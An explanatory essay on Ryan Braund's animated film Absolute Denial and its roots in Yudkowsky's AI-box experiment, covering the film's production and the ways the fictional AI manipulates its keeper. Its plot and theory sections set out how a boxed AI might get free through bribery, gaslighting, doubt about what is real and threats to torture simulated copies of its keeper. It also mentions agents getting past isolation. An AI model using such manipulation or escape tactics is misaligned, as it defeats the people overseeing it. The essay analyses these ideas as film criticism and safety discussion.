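# Absolute Denial (2021): Ryan Braund's animated film about containing a superintelligence

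## The film and the thought experiment behind it

*Absolute Denial* (2021) is a 71-minute British animated science-fiction thriller, hand-drawn in black and white. Ryan Braund, a Sheffield filmmaker, wrote, directed, animated and edited it, and produced it with Chris Hees of Bridge Way Films. Nick Eriksen voices David, a programmer, and Jeremy J. Smith-Sebasto voices Al, the supercomputer that David builds in a warehouse. The name Al, with a lowercase L, is short for Alpha, according to *EIFF 2021*, Ashley's (2021) review for the magazine The Skinny. The fact sheet in Annecy Festival's *Absolute Denial* (2021) lists three more voices, Harry Dyer, Heather Gonzalez and Jef Leeson, and credits the music to Troy Russell.

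Braund had probably made a feature before *Absolute Denial*, though most accounts, including the British Council's entry for the film, call it his first. Animation Magazine's *SC Films Picks Up Sci-Fi Thriller 'Absolute Denial' Ahead of AFM* (2020) gives his debut as *Safehouse*, a 2011 thriller about petty thieves who become test subjects for a police weapon, so it is safer to call *Absolute Denial* his first animated feature. In an interview for Zippy Frames' *Animating Humans and their Computers*, Braund said he had never made a feature before, so he may not count *Safehouse*.

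The story is set in the near future. David thinks the human brain is poorly designed and that a computer could improve on it. He spends his savings on warehouse space and processors, drops his friends and girlfriend, and feeds the machine as much of the world's knowledge as he can download. He also writes a safeguard into its code, the "absolute denial" protocol of the title. The machine, Al, begins to talk, and is curious and very polite. Screen Daily's *A solitary man develops a super-computer in this strikingly ambitious British animation* compares its calm voice to that of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Al's only connections to the world are a monitor and a microphone, so David is, as Ashley points out, its only possible means of escape. Most of the film is a contest between the two of them, and everyone else in David's life is heard only by phone. As Al gets cleverer,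 David becomes more tired and less sure of what is real.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky had people act out almost exactly the situation in the film, where a machine can only talk and one person can let it go. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation. He was arguing with people who proposed keeping a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, in a box. (His own term at the time was "transhuman AI".) An AI box is an isolated computer that lets the AI inside reach the world only through a narrow channel, such as a text screen. The builders would talk to the AI through that channel and release it once they felt sure it was safe.

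Yudkowsky (2002) wrote the dispute out as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware with a single communication line to the programmers. The other answers that this might hold an AI duller than a human, but that a transhuman one would talk its way out, however good the hardware, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker replies that he can always just say no, and that he can't imagine anything even a transhuman mind could say to change that. So the second speaker offers to play the AI in a private chat channel and to pay $10 if he fails to get out.

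The bet works as an argument because the human playing the AI is a much weaker persuader than a superintelligence would be. If even a human can persuade a confident gatekeeper, the gatekeeper's confidence was largely unjustified, and it would be even less justified against something smarter. In his reply of 7 July 2002, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky explains that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine being convinced against their will, and that the experiment was meant to show them they were wrong. No number of losses by the AI player could refute the underlying thesis, though, because a believer can always answer that a real superintelligence would have done better.

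Yudkowsky keeps the full rules on his website, and they explain why the results surprised people. The gatekeeper, the person who alone can decide to let the AI out, must stay and talk for at least two hours. The AI player cannot lose before that time is up, and the conversation can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by arguing, refusing to argue, dropping out of character, or being irrational. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, such as offering a cure for cancer, but may not use real bribes or threats. The only real money involved is the sum that the AI player pays on losing.

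The gatekeeper also has to release the AI deliberately, so tricking them into typing the words that open the box doesn't count. One list member, Michael Wiik, thought the whole protocol was ridiculous because the AI player could lie about following it. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on whether anyone broke the rules, because the AI player wins only when the gatekeeper sends an email admitting to the release. An AI player who could cheat and still get that email would have shown something anyway.

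Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. When another list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused in a reply on 9 July. He didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they would not have fallen for it. He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves they were safe if they didn't know what had worked. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer).

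Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two tests, and both gatekeepers let him out. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. On 8 July, Yudkowsky corrected a correspondent who thought McFadzean had let him out within the two hours, and said it had taken around four.

He later reported three lesser-known games. By then strangers were offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out, so the gatekeepers now stood to lose serious money by releasing him. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, which brought his total to three releases in five games. Then he stopped, saying that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

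### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky's AI-box tests cannot be used to estimate how often a boxed AI would escape. There were only five games, he played the AI in all of them, and no transcripts were released. He himself calls the tests "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy annoyed critics most. In online comments, Ron Garret called the withholding of experimental data "anathema to science" and pointed out that the only evidence of a release is the gatekeeper's statement. He is right that the format leaves no way to check, so outsiders can't rule out that the two players agreed on the result beforehand. There is no sign that they did, and the later losses would be an odd thing to invent.

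Garret then signed up to play the AI himself and lost, though he thought he put up a good fight. While preparing, he came to suspect that the AI player might need secrecy to succeed at all. He could be right, since people say things in private that they would never say for publication, and a gatekeeper who expects the public to read the log has a strong extra motive to hold out.

Within days of the second test, Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box. He suggested that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the test, so that everyone could see how committed the person was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

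One popular guess about how the AI player wins strengthens Finney's worry. The guess is that the AI player steps outside the story and argues that a reported escape would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, so the gatekeeper would do some good by losing. Garret found this theory compelling, though he noted that it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky seemed so troubled by the ethics of his methods. Players disagree over whether the ban on real-world inducements covers such an argument. If the argument did decide the games, they provide hardly any evidence about whether a real AI could be contained, since a real captive AI could not tell its guard that the escape was only pretend. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick.

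Other people have since played the game and published accounts of both wins and losses. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player called Datawitch describes starting out certain of winning and giving up after about four hours against a housemate called Ra. Several people replied that they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease", and one wondered whether most such wins go unreported because nobody finds them interesting.

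The same discussion contains what seems to me the fairest exchange on the subject. A sceptic objected that Datawitch knew no dangerous machine was on the other end, so giving in would do no harm. Datawitch granted that the stakes were lower but replied that the gatekeeper's task was easier too. The gatekeeper had to hold out for two hours rather than permanently, against an ordinary human who could get out only with the gatekeeper's explicit consent. Nobody knows how those differences balance, but the narrow point that Yudkowsky set out to make still holds. Some people who were sure that no words could move them turned out to be wrong, so a plan that relies on one such person's certainty is weak.

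### What Braund took from it

Braund has described the source of his story at least twice, and both descriptions closely fit the AI-box experiment. He told Nagaishi, in an interview for Animation Week, that he had come across a theory that a sufficiently intelligent supercomputer could escape "using nothing but social engineering", which means getting past security by manipulating people instead of machines. In an interview for The Skinny, he told Slater-Williams (2021) about "a social experiment online" meant to prove that an intelligent person or machine could get out of confinement this way, given "some interaction with another person".

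The second version is more telling because it describes an online experiment in which a *person* tries to talk his way out of a prison. Many writers have speculated about machines that manipulate their keepers, but this detail is hard to match with anything except Yudkowsky's role-play. But Braund does not name Yudkowsky or the AI box in either interview, or in a third with Zippy Frames, where he says only that the idea of "humans being hackable" fascinated him.

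The only direct statement that the film draws on Yudkowsky's writings comes from The Wee Review, whose reviewer calls it "self-admittedly inspired" by them and mentions the AI box by name. The reviewer doesn't say where the admission appears. It could be in the credits, or in something Braund said at a screening. Yudkowsky isn't mentioned in the festival's fact sheet or in the synopsis and credits in Shout! Studios' *New Animated Feature From Writer, Director, And Animator Ryan Braund ABSOLUTE DENIAL* (2022), the American distributor's announcement. Of the promotional material, the sales listing *Absolute Denial* in Cinando, a film-trade database, comes closest, describing a programmer who faces "the social engineering of his own sentient supercomputer". This evidence makes the connection very likely, but only one reviewer reports that Braund confirmed it.

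The Italian critic Roberto Paura made the link without citing Braund, perhaps independently. In *Non aprite quella porta alla superintelligenza*, Paura (2021) calls David's project a "real" version of the AI-Box Experiment, which David carries out in spite of himself. Paura also writes that the experiment shows a superintelligence will "(almost) always" find a way out, which overstates the result. Yudkowsky believed something similar before he played any games, and three releases in five games between humans could not establish it.

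Because of the secrecy rule, Yudkowsky published the set-up and the result but not the conversation. This was useful for a screenwriter, since it left Braund to invent the part an audience would most want to watch. Braund told Nagaishi that once he had the idea of a mind that someone could hack, he began to wonder what the process might look like, and at first he pictured it as a mental game of chess.

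Braund also changed the conditions, mostly to the gatekeeper's disadvantage. Russell and McFadzean had a time limit and a small sum to win, and they could return to their lives when the chat closed. David has no time limit and no colleague to relieve him, and he is guarding something he gave up everything to build. He also wants Al to succeed, which the game's rules don't require of a gatekeeper. Braund told Zippy Frames that he wanted to move away from making a statement about technology and closer to paranoia and anxiety, which he knew from his own life. The film uses Yudkowsky's situation but doesn't really take up his dispute over whether boxes are a sound safety measure. It focuses on how a long argument with a cleverer opponent affects the man who has to keep saying no.

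## Writing and animating a feature alone

Braund had been making films for more than a decade before *Absolute Denial*, but he had never taken a formal course in animation. At about 16, he started making short animations in his bedroom with whatever he could find. A biography from Spark CG Society, a Canadian group that runs an animation festival, lists a stop-motion short called *Stick Together*, which won BAFTA's 60 Seconds of Fame award, and *Break-In*, which won best film at Horrorfest. According to the biography, he was 18 when he won the BAFTA award and was its youngest ever winner. But Zippy Frames dates the award to 2008, and Paura gives his age as 33 in November 2021, so he would have been at least 19.

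Braund took a degree in television and film design by distance learning while living in Hull. His live-action graduation film, *Four Thieves and the Not-So Sweet Shop*, won a student award from the Royal Television Society. He then spent several years editing and directing live news for the BBC, including the regional programme *Look North*, and made music videos.

Braund's earlier feature, *Safehouse*, was a live-action film with a small crew. An online database credits him as writer, director, producer and editor, but also lists a cinematographer, a composer, camera assistants and a cast. One of the actors, Harry Dyer, later voiced a character in *Absolute Denial*, which Paura counts as Braund's second feature. Braund told Slater-Williams that he had tried to make a feature "many, many times" over the previous decade. Some projects hadn't felt right, he said, and he lacked the money or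 resources for others because he was always producing them himself.

### Script and research

Braund had a version of the script by 2018. According to Spark CG Society, the film grew out of his screenplay *EXE*, which reached the semi-finals of the Write LA contest that year and the quarter-finals at the Austin Film Festival. Slater-Williams says he was loosely working on the script in late 2019, presumably revising it. Zippy Frames reports that the writing took a year, and that wins at screenwriting competitions convinced Braund he could make the film as a feature. If these were the same contests, "wins" seems to overstate his results, but he did have some outside evidence that the script was good before he gave up a salary for it.

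Braund spent much of the writing time on research. He told Nagaishi that he spent several months reading online about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and collecting jargon that was appropriate and exciting enough for dialogue. He also talked with chatbots, which led to "some interesting exchanges". He started full-time work on the film in January 2020, so these were probably much cruder programs than ChatGPT, which came out almost three years later. A couple of people he met in online forums, who knew more about the subject than he did, advised him and proofread the script.

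Braund told Zippy Frames that he included so much technical detail because he wanted the dialogue to sound natural rather than like "sci-fi mumble", and because he likes to learn something from a film. But he also said that viewers don't need to understand all of it, since the jargon is mainly there to show that David is intelligent and knows what he is doing. His model for this was *The Social Network*, David Fincher's 2010 film about the founding of Facebook. He gave Nick Eriksen, the voice of David, clips from it as a guide to the fast narration.

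Most of the research seems to have gone into the opening. Screen Anarchy's *Imagine 2021 Review* (2021) describes about twenty minutes of narration on what AI can and cannot do, including real cases where things went wrong. The reviewer, who had once had to study some of these subjects for a job, was intrigued but thought the narration was "quite nerdy and probably not for everyone". Screen Daily also found the early part dense with explanation, and thought the film was most engaging once the computer starts to talk. Braund's work on the jargon seems to have appealed to a viewer who knew the field but made the start slow for other people.

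### Leaving work and finding the voices

By the end of 2019 Braund was close to giving up on features. He decided he would always regret not finishing one, so he quit his job. His family gave him a room to stay in, which he used as his studio. Zippy Frames describes this as a year off work and says he had first worked on the film in the evenings, after his day job.

Braund planned to concentrate on the film for a few months and then perhaps look for part-time work to support himself. He had already thrown himself into the project two months before the first British lockdown began in March 2020, though PIFFF, a Paris film festival, writes that he "took advantage" of the lockdown to do so. The lockdown kept him at home and removed the main thing likely to interrupt him. He told Animation Magazine in 2020 that it had allowed him to focus on the drawing.

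Braund found his actors through a casting call on a forum for voice actors. Before he animated anything, he had them read the whole script aloud and listened for places where the pacing was off, a joke wasn't funny or a dramatic scene wasn't dramatic. He could still fix these problems easily at that stage. Because he was doing the animation on his own, he told Zippy Frames, "I didn't have the time to waste". He also made an animatic, a rough version of the film in which simple drawings, timed to the dialogue, show how long each shot will last. Animators use one to settle the editing before they make the final drawings.

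Casting mattered more than in most animated films because Al has no face or body. He appears as text running across a terminal, so nearly all his personality has to come from Jeremy J. Smith-Sebasto's voice. Braund thought the actors had made the film much better, and singled out Smith-Sebasto. The design also saved a lot of work, since one of the two main characters needed almost no character animation.

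### Drawing over himself

Braund animated almost the whole film by rotoscoping, or drawing over filmed footage frame by frame. He acted out the characters' movements on camera and traced the footage on a tablet, though he drew some facial expressions and features without footage. David's movements are therefore based on Braund's, although Eriksen voiced the character.

Braund chose rotoscoping mainly for tone. He told Nagaishi that he wanted to keep the film grounded and that exaggerated characters would have weakened the drama. He also found the technique "incredibly fast" for someone working alone, even though it was painstaking. The speed makes sense because the footage supplies the timing, weight and proportions of every movement, which an animator starting from a blank page has to work out.

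Other sources describe the method differently. Zippy Frames writes that Braund filmed himself as a reference to compare with his animation afterwards, which is a looser practice than tracing. Annecy's fact sheet lists drawing on cels (transparent plastic sheets) and drawing on film, neither of which involves a tablet. Braund's description to Nagaishi is probably the right one, because he did the drawing, his account is the most detailed, and PIFFF also calls the film rotoscoped.

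All the accounts agree that Braund drew more than 30,000 frames, but they disagree about how long it took. Braund told Slater-Williams that he worked ten hours a day for nine months, seven days a week for the first three and six days a week after that. Paura, citing Braund's introduction to the film, gives nine months at ten hours a day, six days a week. Zippy Frames reports that he worked nine or ten hours a day for three months without a day off, then for another nine months with one day off a week, a full year in total. He had originally allowed himself six months, which he later called naive.

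The drawing more likely took nine months in total than a full year. Animation Magazine reported before the American Film Market in November 2020 that the film was finishing post-production and that delivery was imminent. If Braund started in January, nine months of drawing would have ended around the beginning of October, leaving a few weeks for post-production. A full year would have run to the end of December. Zippy Frames may have mistaken the nine-month total for the length of the second stage.

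Braund's 30,000 drawings for the 71-minute film average roughly seven for each second. Cinema normally runs at 24 frames a second, and animators commonly hold each drawing for two frames, which gives twelve drawings a second. Braund held each drawing for an average of between three and four frames. The rate probably varied a lot, with more drawings when David was moving and very few when the picture was a still monitor or an empty room.

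The nine-month schedule comes to about 2,500 hours, or roughly twelve drawings an hour. If Zippy Frames is right about the full year, he worked about 3,100 hours and made just under ten drawings an hour. Both estimates assume that he spent every working hour drawing. He also had to act out and film the scenes, draw the backgrounds and edit, so he must have drawn faster than this.

Twelve drawings an hour is very quick. In Review Online's *Next Time I'm Going to Make a Film About Rainbows* (2024) reports that each frame of *The Peasants*, a feature animated with paintings, took roughly five hours, and that the whole film took more than 200,000 hours. Braund could not have worked anywhere near that level of detail by himself. He was so careful before he began to draw because cutting a single minute of finished animation would have meant losing about 420 drawings, or three and a half days of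 work.

### Black and white in an empty warehouse

Braund says he always knew that the film would be hand-drawn and in black and white. He told Nagaishi that the "binary nature of monochrome" suited a story about a computer, and that he loved the graphic-novel look. He also thought adults wouldn't take the plot seriously unless the film looked harsh and dramatic. Drawing by hand was part of the concept too, because it contrasted an old, organic method with a story about something new and artificial. He drew the film on a tablet, though, which weakens the contrast a little.

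Braund likes animation in which the viewer can see the artist's pencil strokes or, in clay animation, fingerprints. He thinks these imperfections create a stronger connection between artist and audience. This preference suited his pace of one drawing every five minutes. Leaving out colour must also have saved him time, though he doesn't give that as a reason.

The critic for Screen Daily thought Braund had made the most of the limited palette. Computer screens and open doorways throw squares of bright white into dark scenes, rain falls as white arrows, and David casts black shadows, as in film noir. Screen Anarchy's reviewer called the drawing "sketchy but not too abstract" and thought the technology looked real. In the second half, the images become bleaker and the editing more disorienting. Braund told Nagaishi that he was trying to show what severe anxiety feels like there.

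Braund had a dramatic reason as well as a practical one for the warehouse setting. He told Zippy Frames that the film "needed to feel minimal" because David has cut himself off from the world. He accepted that viewers might find this jarring at first, but expected them to see the point as the story went on. David's girlfriend, friends and colleagues are voices on his phone for the same reason. Braund also seems to have picked a story that one person could draw, since each of these characters would have needed a design, filmed movements and hundreds or thousands of drawings to appear in person. This makes it hard to separate the artistic choice from the practical one.

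Two of the films that influenced him also deal with minds and machines. He saw *Ghost in the Shell*, Mamoru Oshii's 1995 Japanese animated film, at 16 or 17, and it was the first animated feature for adults he had come across. He told Nagaishi that he made *Absolute Denial* solely to help fill the gap in the West for films of that kind. He took a grimy world of wires, cables and computer screens from *Pi*, Darren Aronofsky's 1998 debut. He was also in touch with the Latvian animator Gints Zilbalodis, who influenced him by example rather than style. Zilbalodis had made the animated feature *Away* by himself, and Braund reasoned that if someone else could do it, so could he. Zilbalodis's later film *Flow* (2024) won an Oscar, as BFI's *Bouchra* mentions.

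Braund found his composer, Troy Russell, on YouTube. Russell records natural sounds and distorts them digitally into tones and rhythms, so the score, much like the drawings, mixes the organic and the artificial. Screen Daily compared it to the music of Tangerine Dream, the German electronic band, and of the director and composer John Carpenter. Its critic thought the music gave urgency to the early scenes, where the voice-over is heaviest, and praised the sound mix for picking out the whir of the machines, the chirping of crickets and the rain.

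### The budget and the other contributors

Zippy Frames puts the film's budget at £40,000, which includes a value for Braund's own unpaid work. Voice casting and post-production cost £5,000 together. Zippy Frames doesn't break down the other £35,000, but if all of it was for his nine months of animation, he was valuing his time at about £14 an hour. The hourly rate would be lower if the £35,000 also covered equipment or the year of writing. The cash spent was probably much closer to £5,000 than to £40,000.

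Braund was the film's only animator, but he had more help than phrases like "single-handed" suggest. Besides the five voice actors and Russell, the British Council's entry credits Tom Braund as assistant editor and Daniel H. Pereira with additional music. Notastalker, an online film database whose credits may be second-hand, lists Smith-Sebasto as both sound mixer and the voice of Al, and Braund as sound designer. Neither list includes the forum members who proofread the script or the relatives who housed Braund while he drew.

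Braund took the film to the producer Chris Hees, a longtime friend, only after finishing the animatic and the editing. He didn't know what to do with a completed feature, and Hees knew the business better. BAFTA's *The Bigger Picture* (2015), a record of that year's acceptance speech for best short animation, includes Hees among the winners. Hees helped with post-production and advised Braund on where to take the film, which soon had a sales agent.

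## How David tries to contain Al, and how it fails

Most of the plot follows, including what critics have given away about the twist.

David is careless with his money, his health and his friends, but careful with the machine. Paura thinks he has read the main writers on the risks of superintelligence. Screen Anarchy and The Wee Review call him a student, Ashley calls him unemployed, and Paura says he throws away an insecure job, so he could be all of these in turn. He spends three weeks on the project, according to Paura. He starts with a simple "seed" program and trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results so that it gets better at producing them. Al learns from the material David supplies, but mostly from talking to him.

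### The safeguards

David keeps Al in an isolated warehouse with no data connection to the outside world. This air gap should stop Al from copying itself to other machines or doing anything online, however clever it becomes. It seems to work, since none of the critics describes Al breaking out by technical means. But David can remove the air gap, so it contains Al only as long as he is determined to keep it in place.

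Al still needs something to learn from, so David downloads a library and brings it inside. Paura lists the whole of Wikipedia, the arXiv archive of scientific papers and the open-access databases of the major journals, and Screen Daily adds literature and astronomy. The library is meant to give Al the world's knowledge without any means of affecting the world. But because the library describes the world, Al soon realises that the digital space it grew up in is a tiny part of something much larger, and can then want to reach the rest. A collection that size would also cover psychology, negotiation and computer security, and probably the AI-box experiment.

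Al has a monitor and a microphone but no camera, so it shouldn't learn much about David beyond what he chooses to tell it. But Ashley describes Al working out from David's breathing that his mental health is getting worse. In his Film Threat review, Richard Schertzer (2022) also says that Al knows when David is anxious or tired. Typing, as the players did in Yudkowsky's game, would have hidden David's breathing. Because he talks aloud instead, Al can track how close he is to giving in.

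David is stricter about his phone. Paura notes that he never answers it inside the warehouse, in case Al overhears something about life outside. The rule may well keep those conversations from Al, but David gradually stops having them. In *EIFF 2021 – Absolute Denial*, the reviewer for Kneel Before Blog observes that Al becomes David's only social contact. The callers were probably his best protection, because any of them might have told him that he sounded ill or should switch the machine off.

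The absolute denial protocol is the only safeguard inside Al, and critics disagree about what it does. The Wee Review describes code that stops Al from realising that it is fully self-aware, so that it can never harm David or the world. Paura describes an algorithm that keeps Al perfectly content. He says Al needs a little free will to develop its intelligence, and the protocol is meant to stop this freedom from leading it to want to leave its servers. Schertzer says the protocol gives David the upper hand if Al goes rogue, and Screen Daily says it keeps humanity in control.

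Schertzer and Screen Daily describe what the protocol is for rather than how it works, so their descriptions are compatible with either Paura's or The Wee Review's. Those two may also be describing the same idea, since a machine that doesn't know it has a self has no obvious reason to want freedom.

Either mechanism probably works only while Al doesn't know about it. Screen Anarchy calls the protocol secret, but Al finds it. Once Al knows that someone made it content, it can consider what it would otherwise want. Reading a rule against noticing its own self-awareness would also make Al notice it. David's project is to make Al more intelligent, so Al keeps getting better at finding what he has hidden.

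He would also struggle to check that the protocol still worked. Under Yudkowsky's rules, if the gatekeeper asks to inspect the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper sees, because a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. According to Shout! Studios' synopsis, the protocol lulls David into "a false sense of security", which suggests that he would have been more careful without it.

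### From bribes to doubt

After finding the protocol, Al tries to persuade David to let it onto the internet. Paura compares this attempt to the devil tempting Jesus in the desert. Al offers to make David immensely rich, or to help him achieve scientific feats such as predicting earthquakes, mastering nuclear fusion and curing cancer. David keeps refusing.

His refusals make sense even if the offers are honest, because Al could display a cure for cancer on the monitor without leaving the warehouse. But accepting such a gift would also be risky, because David couldn't fully check a reactor design from a mind far cleverer than his, and the reactor might do something besides produce power. Yudkowsky's game leaves this risk out, because the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper chooses to let it go. A gatekeeper may accept the blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape,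 and the AI player still hasn't won.

As David keeps refusing, Al gets nastier. Screen Daily's critic noticed growing belligerence, and Kneel Before Blog's noticed contempt. RMITV's *Fantastic Film Fest 2022 Review* describes gaslighting, and says that even on a second viewing, Al seemed to have been planning its freedom from the start. Al's early politeness may therefore have been a tactic too.

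The RMITV reviewer also asks who the true captor and victim are. The question is fair because Al didn't choose to exist, and David has locked it up and, if Paura is right, designed its mind not to object.

When things start to go wrong, David tries to shut Al down. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper can't arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as it argues for freedom, at least until the minimum time is up. David, however, could have shut Al down the first time Al asked to leave. By the time he tries, he is exhausted and frightened.

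Al's most effective move is to make David doubt that his own world is real. This is more clever than bribery because it undermines David's reason for containing Al, which is the harm it might do outside the warehouse. If the outside world isn't real, or if David is already inside a simulation that Al controls, containing Al protects nobody.

### A million copies and one original

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, made a similar argument in 2010. The blog Slate Star Codex calls it "simulation capture" and retells it with round numbers. A boxed AI tells its gatekeeper that it is running a million copies of him, detailed enough to be conscious, and will torture them unless he opens the box. The gatekeeper answers that he doesn't care about copies. The AI replies that it made them five minutes ago and that they are all hearing this same message, so he must consider how likely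 he is to be the real one.

If the AI is telling the truth, 1,000,001 people share the same memories and seem to be looking at the same screen, but only one of them, the original, is outside the box. None of them can tell from what he sees or remembers whether he is the original. If each one treats all the possibilities as equally likely, he should put his chance of being the original at 1 in 1,000,001, or about 0.0001 per cent. He is then almost certainly someone the AI can torture, so he agrees out of self-interest to let the AI out. The original reasons the same way and opens the real box.

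One reader of Slate Star Codex objected that someone could punch a billion copies of him and he would never have a bloody lip. The original would be unhurt, but every copy would remember making that objection. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* raises the number to a trillion and adds a reward of endless euphoria for minds that open the box, while those that refuse suffer forever.

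The obvious reply is that Al couldn't simulate a million copies of David. It has only exchanged messages with him, and a conversation contains far too little information to rebuild a person's memories. David's computer fills a warehouse and draws as much power as a small apartment block, but it would have to run a million human minds as well as Al's. Al's defenders can answer that the copies needn't be accurate, since a simulated man has no original to compare himself with.

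A doubtful gatekeeper can also include his doubt in the calculation. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI really made the copies, then by the simplest method the chance that he is a copy is just under 1 per cent, and it barely changes if the AI claims a trillion copies instead of a million. But some philosophers give more weight to possibilities with more people in the gatekeeper's position. By their method, he is almost certainly a copy, even if he starts from the same 1 per cent. The argument therefore depends on an unsettled question about probability as well as on the hardware.

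Other people would refuse all such threats on principle. If the AI knows the gatekeeper well enough to copy him, it also knows that he will refuse and switch it off, so it gains nothing by threatening him. Vice's article suggests such a policy, though it calls this the best that anyone might manage. But the AI might have committed itself first to carrying out the threat whatever he says. Then both sides are committed, and it isn't obvious which should give way.

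The case for refusing looks stronger if the gatekeeper cares about more than himself. Only the original's answer affects the real world, so a man who puts everyone else's safety ahead of his own should answer as if he were the original, even if he probably isn't. But he has to commit to this beforehand, and David is in no condition to do so by the time Al raises the subject.

None of the critics mentions Al quoting odds or threatening to torture copies of David, so the film seems to include the doubt in Armstrong's argument but perhaps not the blackmail. Paura compares the twist to a different idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "anthropic capture", from his book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's scenario the AI, rather than the human, has doubts. It considers that the whole physical universe may be a simulation run by an unknown civilisation, and it behaves well in case its simulators reward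 cooperation and switch off machines that try to escape.

In Bostrom's scenario, uncertainty about reality keeps the machine under control. Paura argues that *Absolute Denial* reverses this by having the same uncertainty make the human lose control. Bostrom also imagines a mature superintelligence creating many virtual worlds whose inhabitants may not be able to tell that they are simulated, and Paura thinks Al traps David in exactly this situation. David comes to feel the same anguish that Al felt on discovering its own confinement.

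There is no evidence that Braund knew either argument. He doesn't mention Armstrong or Bostrom in his interviews with Nagaishi, Slater-Williams and Zippy Frames. Al calls David "Dave" in a line that Screen Daily quotes, as the AI in Armstrong's original calls its keeper, but both writers could easily have taken the name from the Dave that HAL talks to.

### Whether Al would have won Yudkowsky's game

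It is unclear from the available accounts whether Al gets out. Paura writes that it frees itself from human confinement, but that David is only "apparently" a prisoner in Al's simulation. Shout! Studios describes the computer "convincing him it has escaped its walls", which could be true even if Al never leaves the warehouse. None of the critics gives away the last scene. Ashley describes kaleidoscopic images that stand for David's confusion, and Kneel Before Blog's reviewer found the ending rather abstract, so the film may be ambiguous about whether Al escapes.

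In Yudkowsky's game, Al would win if David deliberately released it because he had come to believe that his world was a simulation, even if that belief was false. Al would not win if it tricked him into connecting a cable without realising what the cable did, or if he stopped guarding it because he thought it had already gone. All three would be failures for anyone actually trying to contain a machine.

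David also has to hold out for far longer than two hours, and without advice. In the game, the gatekeeper can make the AI player answer "advice" from imaginary friends but can't consult real ones, and David imposes much the same restriction on himself by cutting his friends off. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI has to win over all or most of a committee. That would have suited David much better, since Al would have needed to find a weakness in several people.

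### David's own mind

Braund told Nagaishi that in the second half Al changes from a menacing AI into an embodiment of David's "inner demons", an explanation that has little to do with simulations. Halfway through making the film, Braund realised that "David is very much me". Like David, he had tried to cope with anxiety by shutting himself away with a huge project, and he found it cathartic to get those feelings on screen. Kneel Before Blog's reviewer similarly described Al as a voice for every mistake David has ever made.

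On this reading, David's doubts about reality may be symptoms of illness. The Wee Review lists clues including drugs, references to earlier difficulties, and characters who allude vaguely to "what you've been through", and its reviewer wonders whether David is a reliable narrator. Bubbleblabber's *Review: Absolute Denial* finds it unclear when David's "psychosis" took over, and says that his psyche shatters once the protocol comes up. That would be a strange reaction to a few lines of his own code unless they meant something more to him. The phrase "absolute denial" could describe either a rule in a program or a person's refusal to face something.

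Screen Anarchy's reviewer points out that the film shows only David's viewpoint. Viewers therefore have only his experience as evidence that Al is superintelligent, or that it noticed his breathing. His callers can't confirm much, since he speaks to them outside. If David imagines some of what Al says, he is partly struggling against himself, and an air gap can't prevent that.

But Al could be manipulating David even if David is ill. Braund told Nagaishi that the most interesting part of the story was which vulnerabilities of the human mind someone could exploit. A machine trying to get past an anxious, isolated man would naturally work on his anxiety, and to him the attack might feel just like his illness getting worse. The film therefore still works as a story about containment, despite the ambiguity. David takes precautions with the network, the library, the phone and the code, but none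 to protect his own state of mind, which is what Al attacks.

### Persuasive machines since the film

Researchers can now measure how far a conversation with an AI changes people's minds, though only on much milder questions than David's. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that was trying to persuade them on a political issue. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved their opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a fixed AI-written message did, which implies a total shift of about ten points, and roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found, in an experiment with 5,267 people, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Much stronger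 models have since replaced both. Neither experiment asked anyone to do something they had firmly resolved not to do, so the results show that AI can persuade people, but not that it could get past a gatekeeper. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on a failure of isolation the month before, in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had reached outside systems.

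## Festivals, release and reviews

SC Films International, a British sales agent, took on *Absolute Denial* in November 2020, while Braund was still finishing it. Its job was to find distributors for the film in each country. According to Cinando, it handles the film worldwide for cinemas, television, DVD, streaming and airlines. In a company statement that Animation Magazine carried, chief executive Simon Crowe hoped to premiere the film "at a physical festival in 2021", but this was uncertain because the pandemic had moved many festivals online. Festivals were the film's best chance of getting noticed, because it had no famous actors and its director was little known.

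### The festival run

Sources disagree about where the film had its world premiere. Screen Anarchy, which reviewed it as part of the Imagine film festival in Amsterdam, gives the date as 11 April 2021. Zippy Frames says the premiere was at the Annecy animation festival in France, which ran from 14 to 19 June. The April date is probably right, because Cinando also lists Imagine among the film's festivals, and Screen Anarchy's reviewer mentions "very decent ratings" from paying festival-goers, so this wasn't a private screening for buyers. Zippy Frames calls the Annecy showing the "official premiere", which may only mean it was the first big event of the kind Crowe had wanted.

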